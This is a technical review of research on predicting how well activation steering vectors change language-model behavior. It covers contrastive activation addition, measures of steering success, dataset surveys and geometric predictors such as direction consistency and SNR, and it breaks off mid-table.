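# Predicting which concepts and behaviors a language model can be steered on

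## What steering is and how its success is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs, leaving the trained weights and the user's prompt unchanged. Researchers have used it to make chat models flatter people, refuse requests, and invent facts more or less often. The method takes little compute and works well on some behaviors, but it has almost no effect on others. Even where it works on average, it can push individual answers the wrong way. Researchers therefore want to predict whether steering will work by measuring something about the model before anyone uses the steered version.

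A "concept" here is anything someone wants the model to show more or less of, such as a topic, writing style, personality trait or behavior. A concept's steerability is how far steering moves the model toward it. Researchers measure this in several incompatible ways, which cause some of the contradictions in their findings about predicting steerability.

### From text to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding text (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, master's thesis, Tübingen). Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, the model used for much of the early evidence on steering, has 32 layers and vectors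 of 4,096 numbers. The numbers at a given layer and token position are called activations.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and block_ℓ is the computation that layer performs. The running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so a vector that someone adds at layer 13 travels on to layer 14 and all the later ones, and each of them computes something slightly different as a result.

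After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per possible next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the total of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

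### Building a steering vector and adding it

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from contrastive pairs, two inputs that differ in whether they show the concept. Braun gives an example for "myopic reward", a preference for a small payoff now over a larger one later. The question offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The positive input is the question followed by "B", and the negative input is the question followed by "A". The inputs are otherwise identical, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other should cancel whatever the two have in common.

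The researcher runs the model on both inputs, records the activations at one layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracts the negative from the positive. That is one difference vector. The steering vector s is the average over N questions:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ is the answer that matches the concept, yᵢ⁻ is the answer that does not, and a is the activations at the chosen layer. The vector s also equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, so it runs from the center of the negative activations to the center of the positive ones.

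If the matching answer were always "B", the vector would partly represent the letter B. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomize which letter goes with the concept. To test how many pairs are enough, Braun computed vectors for 36 behaviors from subsets of different sizes. With 150 pairs, most of these vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs for the same behavior (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). He used 250 pairs.

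To steer, one replaces the activations a at the chosen layer with

a + λs

during generation. The number λ is the steering strength, and a negative λ pushes away from the concept. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model. They added the vector at all token positions after the user's prompt, whereas Tan and colleagues describe adding it at the last token position. One of the published examples asks the 7B model about eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2 the model calls this a great idea, and at strength −2 it regrets that such a diet is unhealthy.

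Some papers compute steering vectors from longer texts rather than answer letters. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) has the model write whole responses under instructions to show or not show a trait, and averages the activations over all the response tokens. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 texts that show the concept and 50 that do not. The subtraction is the same in each case, but the texts differ, and so do the lengths of the resulting vectors. A strength of 1 may therefore not change the activations by the same amount in two different papers. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common length across behaviors for this reason.

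### Prompting and fine-tuning

Steering competes with two older methods. One is prompting, which puts the request into the text the model reads. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) uses a single template for this, "You are" plus a description of the persona, followed by the question. Chat models also accept a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

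Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of the wanted output. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices whose product the model adds to a weight matrix, so there are far fewer numbers to learn. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on the same kind of two-answer questions they used for their vectors. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs, while making a steering vector took less than five minutes on one.

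### Success on questions with two answers

When the model has only two answers to choose from, success is a matter of arithmetic. Tan and colleagues define the logit difference

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

which is positive when the model leans toward the answer that matches the concept. The shift Δm is m with steering minus m without it. Braun uses the shift at strength 1 as his effect size.

Panickssery and colleagues had reported the probability of the matching answer. If only the two answers count, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the logit difference, so it rises whenever m rises. But the same change in m can produce very different changes in probability. Raising m from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 3 to 4 takes it from 0.95 to 0.98. A concept that the model already favors will therefore look much less steerable in probabilities than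 in logits. Tan and colleagues prefer logits because they expect them to respond more nearly in proportion to a change in the activations. However, a logit shift need not change any answer. A model that goes from m = −3 to m = −2 has moved toward the concept but still picks the other option.

A single shift depends on the strength that produced it. So Tan and colleagues compute the average m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line through the seven points by least squares, and call the slope of the line the steerability of the concept. Three strengths are enough to see how this works. Suppose the average logit difference is −0.5 at strength −1, 0.4 at strength 0 and 1.9 at strength 1. The strengths average to zero, so the slope is the sum of strength times logit difference, divided by the sum of the squared strengths:

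[(−1)(−0.5) + (0)(0.4) + (1)(1.9)] / [1 + 0 + 1] = 2.4 / 2 = 1.2

Each unit of strength raises the logit difference by about 1.2. Another concept, with averages of −2.4, 0 and 0, has the same slope, although positive steering does nothing for it and the whole effect comes from steering the model away from the concept. A high slope is therefore good evidence that the vector has some effect on the answers, but weaker evidence that it can strengthen the behavior.

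Averages over questions have a blind spot of their own. Here are invented shifts in the logit difference for two concepts, on five questions each:

| Question | Concept P | Concept Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Average shift | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share below zero | 0% | 40% |

The average shift is the same, but steering on Q makes two in five answers worse. Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable, and on several of their datasets almost half the inputs were. They count an input as anti-steerable when the line through its own logit differences slopes downward. Braun uses a slightly different definition, based on whether the input's shift at strength 1 is below zero, so an input can meet one condition and fail the other. The share of anti-steerable inputs also doesn't reflect the size of the shifts, so a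 shift of −0.01 counts as much as one of −5.

### Success as a change in the next token

Billa studies completions that have one correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", rather than attitudes. He picks a target answer and separates the prompts for which it is correct from the rest. The steering vector is the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second, and he adds it to the model's activations on prompts where the target is wrong. He measures success by the rise in the target token's probability, ΔP. In one demonstration, he steers prompts whose answer is "London" toward "Paris".

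The target now competes with the whole vocabulary instead of one alternative, so a vector can raise the target's logit considerably and still leave ΔP near zero if another token's logit stays much higher. The task is also different, and what predicts whether a model can be steered to name the wrong city may not predict whether it can be steered to be more agreeable. Billa also scores a concept family by its largest ΔP, which is a more generous measure than an average over layers.

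### Success in free text

Most people who want to steer a chatbot want it to write differently, and its choice of an answer letter or a single token is only a proxy for that. The usual solution is to have a second language model grade the output. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate answers for the target behavior from 1 to 10, though some ratings must have been lower, because their tables contain averages below 1. The ratings do not always match the answer-letter results. At strength 1, the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic option in the 13B model, from 0.63 to 0.60. In free text from the 7B model, the average sycophancy rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, but a forecast checked against only one of these measures could easily fail on the other.

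Bas and Novak have GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 on trait adherence, coherence and relevance. Trait adherence is how strongly the response shows the trait, coherence is its fluency and internal logic, and relevance is whether it stays on the question. A trait score alone is not enough, because a page of nothing but emojis scores very well on emoji use.

Measures of steering success also need to account for the model's unsteered score. Without it, a trait that starts at 95 out of 100 and one that never moves from 5 would both count as failures, although the first has little room to rise. Zeng and colleagues score each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, and again at strength 2.5, averaging over the layers they tried. They call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 unsteered and gains no more than 10 points. A trait that starts below 70 is "steerable" if it gains at least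 10 points and its score trends upward with strength at one layer or more. It is "intractable" if it gains no more than 10, as is any trait for which the model does not produce usable positive examples. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoffs are rough, and a trait that starts at 75 and gains 15 fits none of the categories.

Fan and colleagues give every response one of three labels instead of a score on a scale. In their example, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is emoji use. A plain definition is under-steered because the concept is missing. A definition with a few emojis is successful. A string of emojis with no definition is over-steered because it no longer answers the question. They exclude any combination of prompt and concept where the concept appears without steering, since its presence would not show that steering worked. GPT-5-nano assigns the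 labels. On a sample of 600 responses, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

These labels also show why a slope is a poor summary of free-text results. As the strength increases, under-steered responses become rarer and over-steered ones more common, so the share of successes rises and then falls. A more useful measure is the width of the range of strengths, if any, at which the model shows the concept and still answers the question.

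### What a forecast has to get right

Whether a new concept can be steered at all depends on a cutoff, such as the 10 points in Zeng and colleagues. If it can, the average shift, the slope and ΔP measure how strongly. A forecast of strength can still be useless to someone who needs nearly every answer to move the right way. That person needs a forecast of the share of anti-steerable examples, which cannot be worked out from the average shift, as concept Q shows.

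Most studies evaluate a forecast by correlating it with measured steerability across concepts. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it reaches 1 whenever a higher forecast always goes with higher steerability, even if the relationship isn't linear. Many of the headline results are Spearman correlations, which measure only how well the forecast orders the concepts. A forecast could have a Spearman correlation of 1 across 36 concepts even if steering barely moved the model on any of them.

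## How much steerability differs between behaviors

Tan and colleagues made the first broad survey of how unevenly steering works. Earlier papers had mostly reported the average effect on a dataset, so readers could not see how much it varied between inputs.

### Forty multiple-choice datasets

Most of the behaviors in the survey come from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of more than 100 question sets that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. A language model wrote the 1,000 questions in each set, and each set covers a single trait or attitude. Tan and colleagues drew three sets at random from each category of persona questions and added sets on sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk, for a total of 40. The behaviors include political liberalism, interest in music, the belief that life has no meaning, and the wish to avoid being shut down.

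The slope of logit difference against steering strength is high for some datasets, including one about whether the model would accept a change to a neutral goal. In that dataset, the slopes for individual questions vary a lot but cluster around one positive value. In datasets with low slopes, the questions more often split into two clusters, as they do for myopic reward, and in some datasets one cluster has negative slopes. Tan and colleagues call many behaviors unsteerable because their median slopes are so low. However, when the questions form two clusters, a median near zero can hide large effects in both directions.

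The choice of layer does not seem to explain why some behaviors were hard to steer. Tan and colleagues added every vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat or layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. When they repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. Changing the range of steering strengths did not alter the overall pattern either.

Largely the same datasets are hard to steer on in both models. The Spearman correlation between the models' slopes was 0.77, even though they differ in size, architecture and training data. When Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B were added, correlations were high for every pair of models. The ordering of datasets also stayed similar when Tan and colleagues inserted instructions for or against the behavior into the system prompt or the user's message. Slopes under the altered prompts correlated with the original slopes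 at 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, although steering was somewhat weaker on average. The correlation between the two models' slopes fell to 0.59 under the altered prompts.

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. That is a fair description of how datasets rank, though a correlation of 0.77 between models leaves about 40% of the variation in ranks unshared (1 − 0.77² ≈ 0.41). The spread of slopes within a dataset is less consistent across models, with a correlation of 0.47 between Llama and Qwen. A trial on a small model is therefore a decent guide to which concepts will be hard to steer on a larger one, but a weaker guide to how much the vector's effect will vary between individual answers.

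The dataset can also affect how steerable a behavior looks. Both models were tested on the same questions and answer options, so a badly written dataset could make a behavior look hard to steer in both. Tan and colleagues list small or low-quality datasets among their possible explanations, and they trace part of the variation between questions to the answer format, such as whether the answer that matches the behavior is A or B.

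Braun used 36 datasets from the same collection, all on Llama 2 7B Chat. The share of anti-steerable examples, those that steering pushes the wrong way, ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and was about a third overall. A vector unrelated to the behavior would probably push about half the answers the wrong way, so steering does no better than chance on the worst datasets.

Braun also compared seven versions of the texts from which he computed the vectors. The versions differed in whether they contained an instruction about the behavior, five example answers, or the answer itself. On the six most steerable datasets, the average shift in the logit difference ranged from 2.12 to 3.15 across versions, and 9.5% to 22.5% of examples were anti-steerable. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the examples were anti-steerable, and the average shift was negative for some versions.

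Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in quite different directions when they came from different versions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Mostly the same datasets were still easy or hard to steer, and the correlation across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of versions. Correlations across individual questions varied far more, and some were negative. So a dataset's difficulty is fairly stable, but which of its answers go wrong depends on the vector.

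Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) also call steerability "primarily dataset-dependent" in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper with the same results. They caution that they tested only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

### 150 concepts in free text

The largest survey of steering in free-text responses is ASTEER, which Fan and colleagues built in 2026, partly to train a classifier that predicts the outcome of steering. They tested every concept on the same 50 prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction set, so unlike in the multiple-choice surveys, differences between concepts cannot come from some having worse test questions. The survey contains 1.42 million steered responses from three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

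Fan and colleagues build the steering vector for each concept in two ways. One is the usual difference of means. The other uses the weights of a probe, a linear classifier trained to tell the activations of positive texts from those of negative texts. They try 45 strengths for the difference of means and 18 for the probe, which gives 150 × 50 × (45 + 18) × 3 = 1,417,500 responses.

The 150 concepts fall into three groups of 50. The "low" level covers format and surface form, such as emojis, uppercase or a JSON object. The "mid" level covers discourse, such as asking a clarifying question, giving a warning or keeping a formal tone. The "high" level covers personas, topics and overall framing, such as answering as a lawyer or mentioning physics. This table gives the percentage of responses that showed the concept and still answered the prompt:

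| Model | Vector | Surface form | Discourse | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

Surface form has the lowest success rate in every row, between 41% and 52% of the rate for discourse. Discourse is always ahead of persona or topic, by about three points at most.

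All of these rates look poor, partly because they average over every strength tried, including many that were much too weak or much too strong. Suppose a vector works on every prompt at 5 of the 45 strengths and fails at the other 40. Its average success rate is only 11%, but it works every time if you use one of those five strengths. A vector that works on the same 11% of prompts at every strength has the same average, but choosing a different strength won't improve it.

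The best achievable result is therefore higher than the table suggests. Fan and colleagues measure it in two ways. The first uses the single steering strength that works best for a concept across all prompts, which is what most people do in practice. The second tries different strengths on each prompt and counts a success if any of them works, which gives the upper limit on what a given vector can do.

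The averages fall short of this limit by different amounts for different concepts because the range of strengths that work varies so much. Some concepts go from under-steered to over-steered within a small increase in strength, so almost no strength produces a response that shows the concept and still makes sense. Others change gradually and have a wide range of usable strengths. The usable strengths themselves also differ, so a strength that suits one concept may have no effect on another or make the response incoherent. The prompt also affects which strengths work, but less than the concept does. A low rate for surface form could therefore mean that these vectors rarely work at any strength or that they work only within a narrow range, and the table does not show which.

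Excluding the prompts on which a concept appears without steering also affects the comparison. Chat models often write formally anyway, for example, so the prompts left for testing formal writing are those on which the model didn't, and these may well be harder to steer on.

### Concepts that require an exact word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the averaging problem. It chooses the steering strength for each concept on a validation set, then tests the vector on new questions. The benchmark covers 72 concepts across personality, sentiment and language features, with eight concepts at each of three levels in every area. Level 1 concepts are what to express, such as autonomy; level 2 concepts are how to express it, such as presenting decisions as self-made; and level 3 concepts are exact pieces of text, such as the word "self-authored". In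 the language area, the corresponding targets are more redundancy, an immediate paraphrase, and the characters "(i.e.,".

GPT-4.1-mini grades from 0 to 4 how well each response conveys the concept. Averaging the published scores over the three areas gives:

| Model | Vector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference of means | 3.02 | 2.90 | 0.09 |
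| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 3.10 | 2.91 | 2.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Difference of means | 2.67 | 2.58 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RePS | 2.91 | 2.75 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference of means | 2.65 | 2.73 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RePS | 2.91 | 2.87 | 1.02 |

With the difference of means, level 2 concepts are about as easy to steer as level 1 concepts, and slightly easier on Llama, but at level 3 the vectors do almost nothing. Xu and colleagues describe control as degrading as the target becomes more specific, which misleadingly suggests a steady decline for this method. Tuning the strength did not help. On Gemma, the best strength for level 1 concepts ranged from 3 to 8, but for 18 of the 24 level 3 concepts the selected strength was 1, the lowest value in the published settings. This is probably because stronger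 steering damaged the response without ever producing the required word.

This ordering broadly agrees with ASTEER. In both, the most concrete level is clearly the hardest to steer and the other two are close together, so neither supports the idea that steering gets steadily easier as concepts get more abstract. They differ in how hard the most concrete level is. In ASTEER, steering surface form succeeds a little less than half as often as steering discourse, whereas steering barely changes the level 3 score. The choice of concepts probably explains much of this difference. All the level 3 concepts call for exact text, whereas ASTEER's surface-form concepts also include writing in Chinese or using emojis, which a model can do in many different ways.

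The level 3 failure also depends on how the researcher builds the vector. RePS trains the steering vector directly on the example answers, while the difference of means only averages activations. RePS scores 2.02 at level 3 on Gemma and a little over 1 on the other two models. The writing is less fluent, however. For level 3 language features on Gemma, the fluency score is 2.89 with RePS and 3.66 with the difference of means. Still, if RePS can steer a model toward a given word, some direction in the model's activations produces that word, even though the difference of means does not find it.

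### Abstraction as a predictor

Labels like "abstract" and "surface-level" take seconds to assign and require no measurement of the model, but they cannot explain how much steerability varies in the multiple-choice surveys. Nearly all the behaviors in these surveys are traits, beliefs and goals, which would all be labeled abstract. Yet the share of anti-steerable examples ranges from 3% to 50% across Braun's 36 datasets.

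The term "surface-level" also conflates whether a concept is about the surface of the text with whether it requires one exact form, which Xu and colleagues treat separately. Their language features are about the surface, but at level 1 they can be steered about as well as personality, with difference-of-means concept scores on Gemma of 3.12 for language features and 3.16 for personality. On Qwen and Llama, language features do slightly better than personality. These vectors fail when exact wording is required, including for personality and sentiment.

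Each level in ASTEER also mixes dissimilar concepts. The surface-form level includes both emojis and "exactly 3 bullet points", which Fan and colleagues kept even though it seemed impossible to steer. "Mentions a specific named country" counts as high-level, although a single word satisfies it. The average for a group of 50 is therefore little help in predicting the steerability of a new concept, which someone has to place in a group by judgment.

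Even where the label orders concepts correctly, it does not predict their absolute success rates. With probe vectors, steering succeeds more often on surface form in Gemma (14.7%) than on discourse in Qwen (13.2%). Part of that gap may come from the choice of strengths to test, since the strengths that suit a probe vector differ between models. But someone who knows only that a concept is "surface-level" still cannot tell whether to expect a success rate of 7% or 15%.

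Steering with a difference-of-means vector will probably fail if the concept is an exact word or string, at least on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters like the ones Xu and colleagues tested. It probably won't work well for exact counts either, though the evidence for that is weaker. For most other concepts, including nearly all the traits and attitudes that people want to steer, the level of abstraction is of very little use in predicting steerability, and a forecast has to be based on the model's own activations.

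## Cluster separation and consistent difference vectors as predictors

Averaging the difference vectors into a steering vector removes information about how much they vary across contrastive pairs. The recorded activations still contain that information, so the predictors of steerability that take the least compute start from them. One checks whether the difference vectors point the same way, and another checks whether the positive and negative activations form separate clusters. Neither requires running the steered model.

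### Agreement between difference vectors

Let vᵢ be the difference vector of pair i, so that the steering vector s is the average of v₁ to vₙ. Direction consistency is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors and s:

consistency = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ · s) / (|vᵢ| |s|)

The dot product vᵢ · s multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and |s| is the length of s. Braun and colleagues call this quantity directional agreement, while Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, call it mean μ alignment.

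The formula simplifies if every difference vector has the same length L. Since the average of the vᵢ is s,

consistency = (s · s) / (L |s|) = |s| / L

Averaging shortens the result when the pairs' difference vectors point in different directions, and consistency is the fraction of the original length that remains. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles average to a vector of length 0.71.

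Difference vectors with nothing in common still score above zero. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so the dot products between different vectors are close to zero. Only the n terms of the form vᵢ · vᵢ = L² remain in |s|², which gives

|s|² = (1/n²) × nL² = L²/n

and a consistency of about 1/√n. That is 0.5 for 4 pairs and 0.06 for 250 pairs. The floor is above zero because each difference vector is also part of the average on the other side of the comparison. Comparing s with difference vectors from fresh pairs would bring the floor down to zero.

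### Distance relative to spread

The discriminability index, d', uses only the line through the two group means, which is the line along which the steering vector points. Each activation has a position on this line. With σ₊² and σ₋² for the variances of the positive and negative positions,

d' = |s| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

The numerator is |s| because the two means lie exactly that far apart.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the same distance with the spread in every direction, not just along the line:

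SNR = |s|² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

Here tr Σ⁺ is the variance of the positive activations summed over all coordinates, and tr Σ⁻ is the same sum for the negative activations. If all the spread were along the line, SNR would equal d'²/2. Spread perpendicular to the line lowers SNR but doesn't change d'.

Two invented concepts with four pairs each, in a space of only two dimensions, show how the measures behave:

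| Pair | A: negative | A: positive | A: cosine with s | B: negative | B: positive | B: cosine with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.97 | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.71 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0) | (1.2, −0.5) | 0.97 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0.71 |
| 3 | (−0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.99 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | −0.71 |
| 4 | (−1.1, 0) | (1.1, −0.2) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.71 |

For concept A, the negatives average (−1, 0) and the positives (1, 0), so s = (2, 0). The first difference vector is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 2/√4.25 = 0.97 with s, and the average cosine over the four pairs is 0.98. Both groups have a variance of 0.025 along the line (dividing by four, the number of points), so d' = 2/√0.025 = 12.6. The positives also have a variance of 0.145 in the vertical direction, for a total of 0.170, so SNR = 4/(0.025 + 0.170) = 20.5.

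For concept B, s = (1, 0). The third difference vector, (−1, 1), points partly against s, and consistency is only 0.35. Four perpendicular vectors would give 0.5, but consistency is lower here because the third vector points in exactly the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The variance along the line is 1.25 in each group, so d' = 1/√1.25 = 0.89. The positives also have a vertical variance of 2.5, so SNR = 1/(1.25 + 3.75) = 0.2.

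Consistency depends on how positives are paired with negatives, but d' and SNR do not. Suppose each of B's negatives had been paired with the positive whose first coordinate is one greater, so that (−2, 0) went with (−1, 1), (−1, 0) with (0, −2), and so on. The steering vector, d' and SNR would stay the same, but consistency would rise from 0.35 to 0.58.

In real data, the two members of a pair share a question. The questions may differ so much in topic that both clusters are very wide, even though switching the answer always changes the activations in the same way. Such a concept would have a consistency near 1 and a low SNR. A concept can't have a high SNR and a low consistency, because if both clusters are tight compared with the distance between them, every difference vector lies close to s.

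### Capacity and dimension

Bhattarai and Alhanai borrow two further measures from research on the geometry of neural networks. Manifold capacity is based on how easily a flat boundary separates the groups after a random projection, which squashes the activations into fewer dimensions:

capacity = 2 / N_crit

N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection leaves the groups separable with high probability. The calculation treats each group as its convex hull, the smallest solid shape without dents that contains all its points. In the two-dimensional example, projecting onto a line at a random angle keeps A's groups apart about 83% of the time. B's groups overlap at every angle, because two of the negatives, (0, 0) and (1, 0), lie inside the positives' convex hull.

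Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a cloud of points really extends, which may be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Bhattarai and Alhanai estimate it for the cloud of difference vectors with a method called Two-NN, which Elena Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each point it takes the distance to the nearest neighbor, rᵢ₁, and to the second nearest, rᵢ₂. In its simplest form the estimate is

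dimension ≈ n / Σ ln(rᵢ₂ / rᵢ₁)

The ratio of the two distances shrinks as the dimension grows. Its median is 2 for points scattered evenly along a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions.

The intrinsic dimension of the difference vectors is unlikely to predict steerability well, because it depends only on the distances between them. Adding the same vector to all of them would change the steering vector but leave those distances, and therefore the intrinsic dimension, unchanged.

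### Results for Llama 2 on 36 behaviors

Braun and colleagues tested consistency and d' on Llama 2 7B Chat, using activations from layer 13. For each of the 36 multiple-choice datasets, they computed both measures from 250 training pairs, then steered at strength 1 on 500 other questions.

Across six groups of six datasets, ordered from most to least steerable, average consistency falls at every step: 0.48, 0.42, 0.34, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.19. Across individual datasets, consistency has a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the average shift in the logit difference and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable examples.

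With a correlation of 0.76, consistency is a useful predictor of steerability but will often be wrong. If both quantities follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the more consistent of two randomly chosen datasets is also the more steerable about 78% of the time. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 36 datasets, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.87.

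Even the most steerable behaviors fall far short of a single shared direction. For difference vectors of equal length, consistency is related to c, the average cosine similarity between two different difference vectors, by

consistency² = c + (1 − c)/n

With 250 pairs, a consistency of 0.48 corresponds to c = 0.23, and 0.19 corresponds to c = 0.03. So in the least steerable group, the difference vectors from two questions about the same behavior are almost at right angles.

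Braun also compared the lengths of the vectors. A typical difference vector is about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. This is not separate evidence from consistency, because if the difference vectors were all the same length, the ratio would be 1/consistency, which gives 2.1 and 5.3 for the two groups. The lengths do count against another explanation, that steering fails because a single strength is too strong for some questions and too weak for others. Relative to their average, the lengths vary about as much in the most steerable datasets as in the least steerable ones, so the problem seems to be the vectors' directions.

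Datasets whose positive and negative activations are better separated also tend to be more steerable. Braun and colleagues rescaled the line between the two means so that the negative mean sits at −1 and the positive mean at 1. For one of the most steerable datasets, about accepting a change to a neutral goal, the activations cluster tightly around those two points. For one of the least steerable, about average utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being), the groups overlap heavily and spread over a range several times wider than the gap between the means. Across the 36 datasets, d' has a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with consistency and also correlates significantly with the size of the shift and the share of anti-steerable examples.

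Braun also measured separation using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the line along which the groups lie farthest apart relative to their spread. Even a dataset that was hard to steer on showed no overlap along that line, so clear separation there does not guarantee that steering will be easy. The d' values along this line did not correlate significantly with those along the line between the means.

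The clean separation is probably an artifact of having so many dimensions. Braun fitted the logistic regression line to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, then measured separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, some flat boundary will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Braun concludes that separation predicts reliability whichever line is used, partly because the values from logistic regression correlated with those along the line between the means. But the evidence is much better for the line between the means, which is the one that steering follows. Perfect accuracy from a linear probe on its own training data is therefore very weak evidence that a difference-of-means vector will work.

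### How quickly the vector settles

Consistency also affects how many pairs a steering vector needs. Braun compared vectors from small subsets with the 500-pair vectors. In most datasets, 100 pairs were enough for an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and the more steerable datasets needed fewer.

The size of the difference follows from the value of c. If the difference vectors have equal lengths, the expected cosine similarity between a vector from k of the pairs and the vector from all 500 is approximately

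√[(c + (1 − c)/500) / (c + (1 − c)/k)]

For the most steerable group (c = 0.23), this gives 0.87 with 10 pairs and 0.99 with 100. For the least steerable group (c = 0.03), it gives about 0.5 and 0.9. These estimates fit Braun's measurements well, so fast convergence reflects high consistency and is not a third predictor alongside consistency and d'.

They also show that collecting more pairs won't make steering reliable for a concept whose difference vectors have low consistency. With 250 pairs, the steering vector is already close to its final direction, even in the hardest datasets, but steering still fails on about half of the test questions. The average difference is stable, but few of the individual differences point in its direction.

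The consistency of difference vectors can only be used to rank concepts by how easily they can be steered if the vectors were built in the same way. When Braun added instructions about the behavior to the training prompts, agreement between the difference vectors rose sharply, but steering worked no better.

### Results for six newer models

All of these results come from one model, released in 2023. Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Of their 38 datasets, 26 cover personality traits, beliefs and goals from the Model-Written Evaluations. The other 12 are about steering a model toward the right answer rather than toward a trait. Five of these contain true and false statements, such as definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. The other seven come from SafetyBench,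 a multiple-choice test on topics such as physical health, privacy and illegal activities, where the positive answer is the safe one.

They used half of each dataset to build the steering vector and compute the measures, and the other half to test steering. Steerability was the slope of the logit difference against steering strength, as in Tan and colleagues. They repeated this at every layer and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. The table gives the Pearson correlation with steerability, followed by the Spearman correlation:

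| Model | SNR | Direction consistency | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.21 / −0.08 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.12 |
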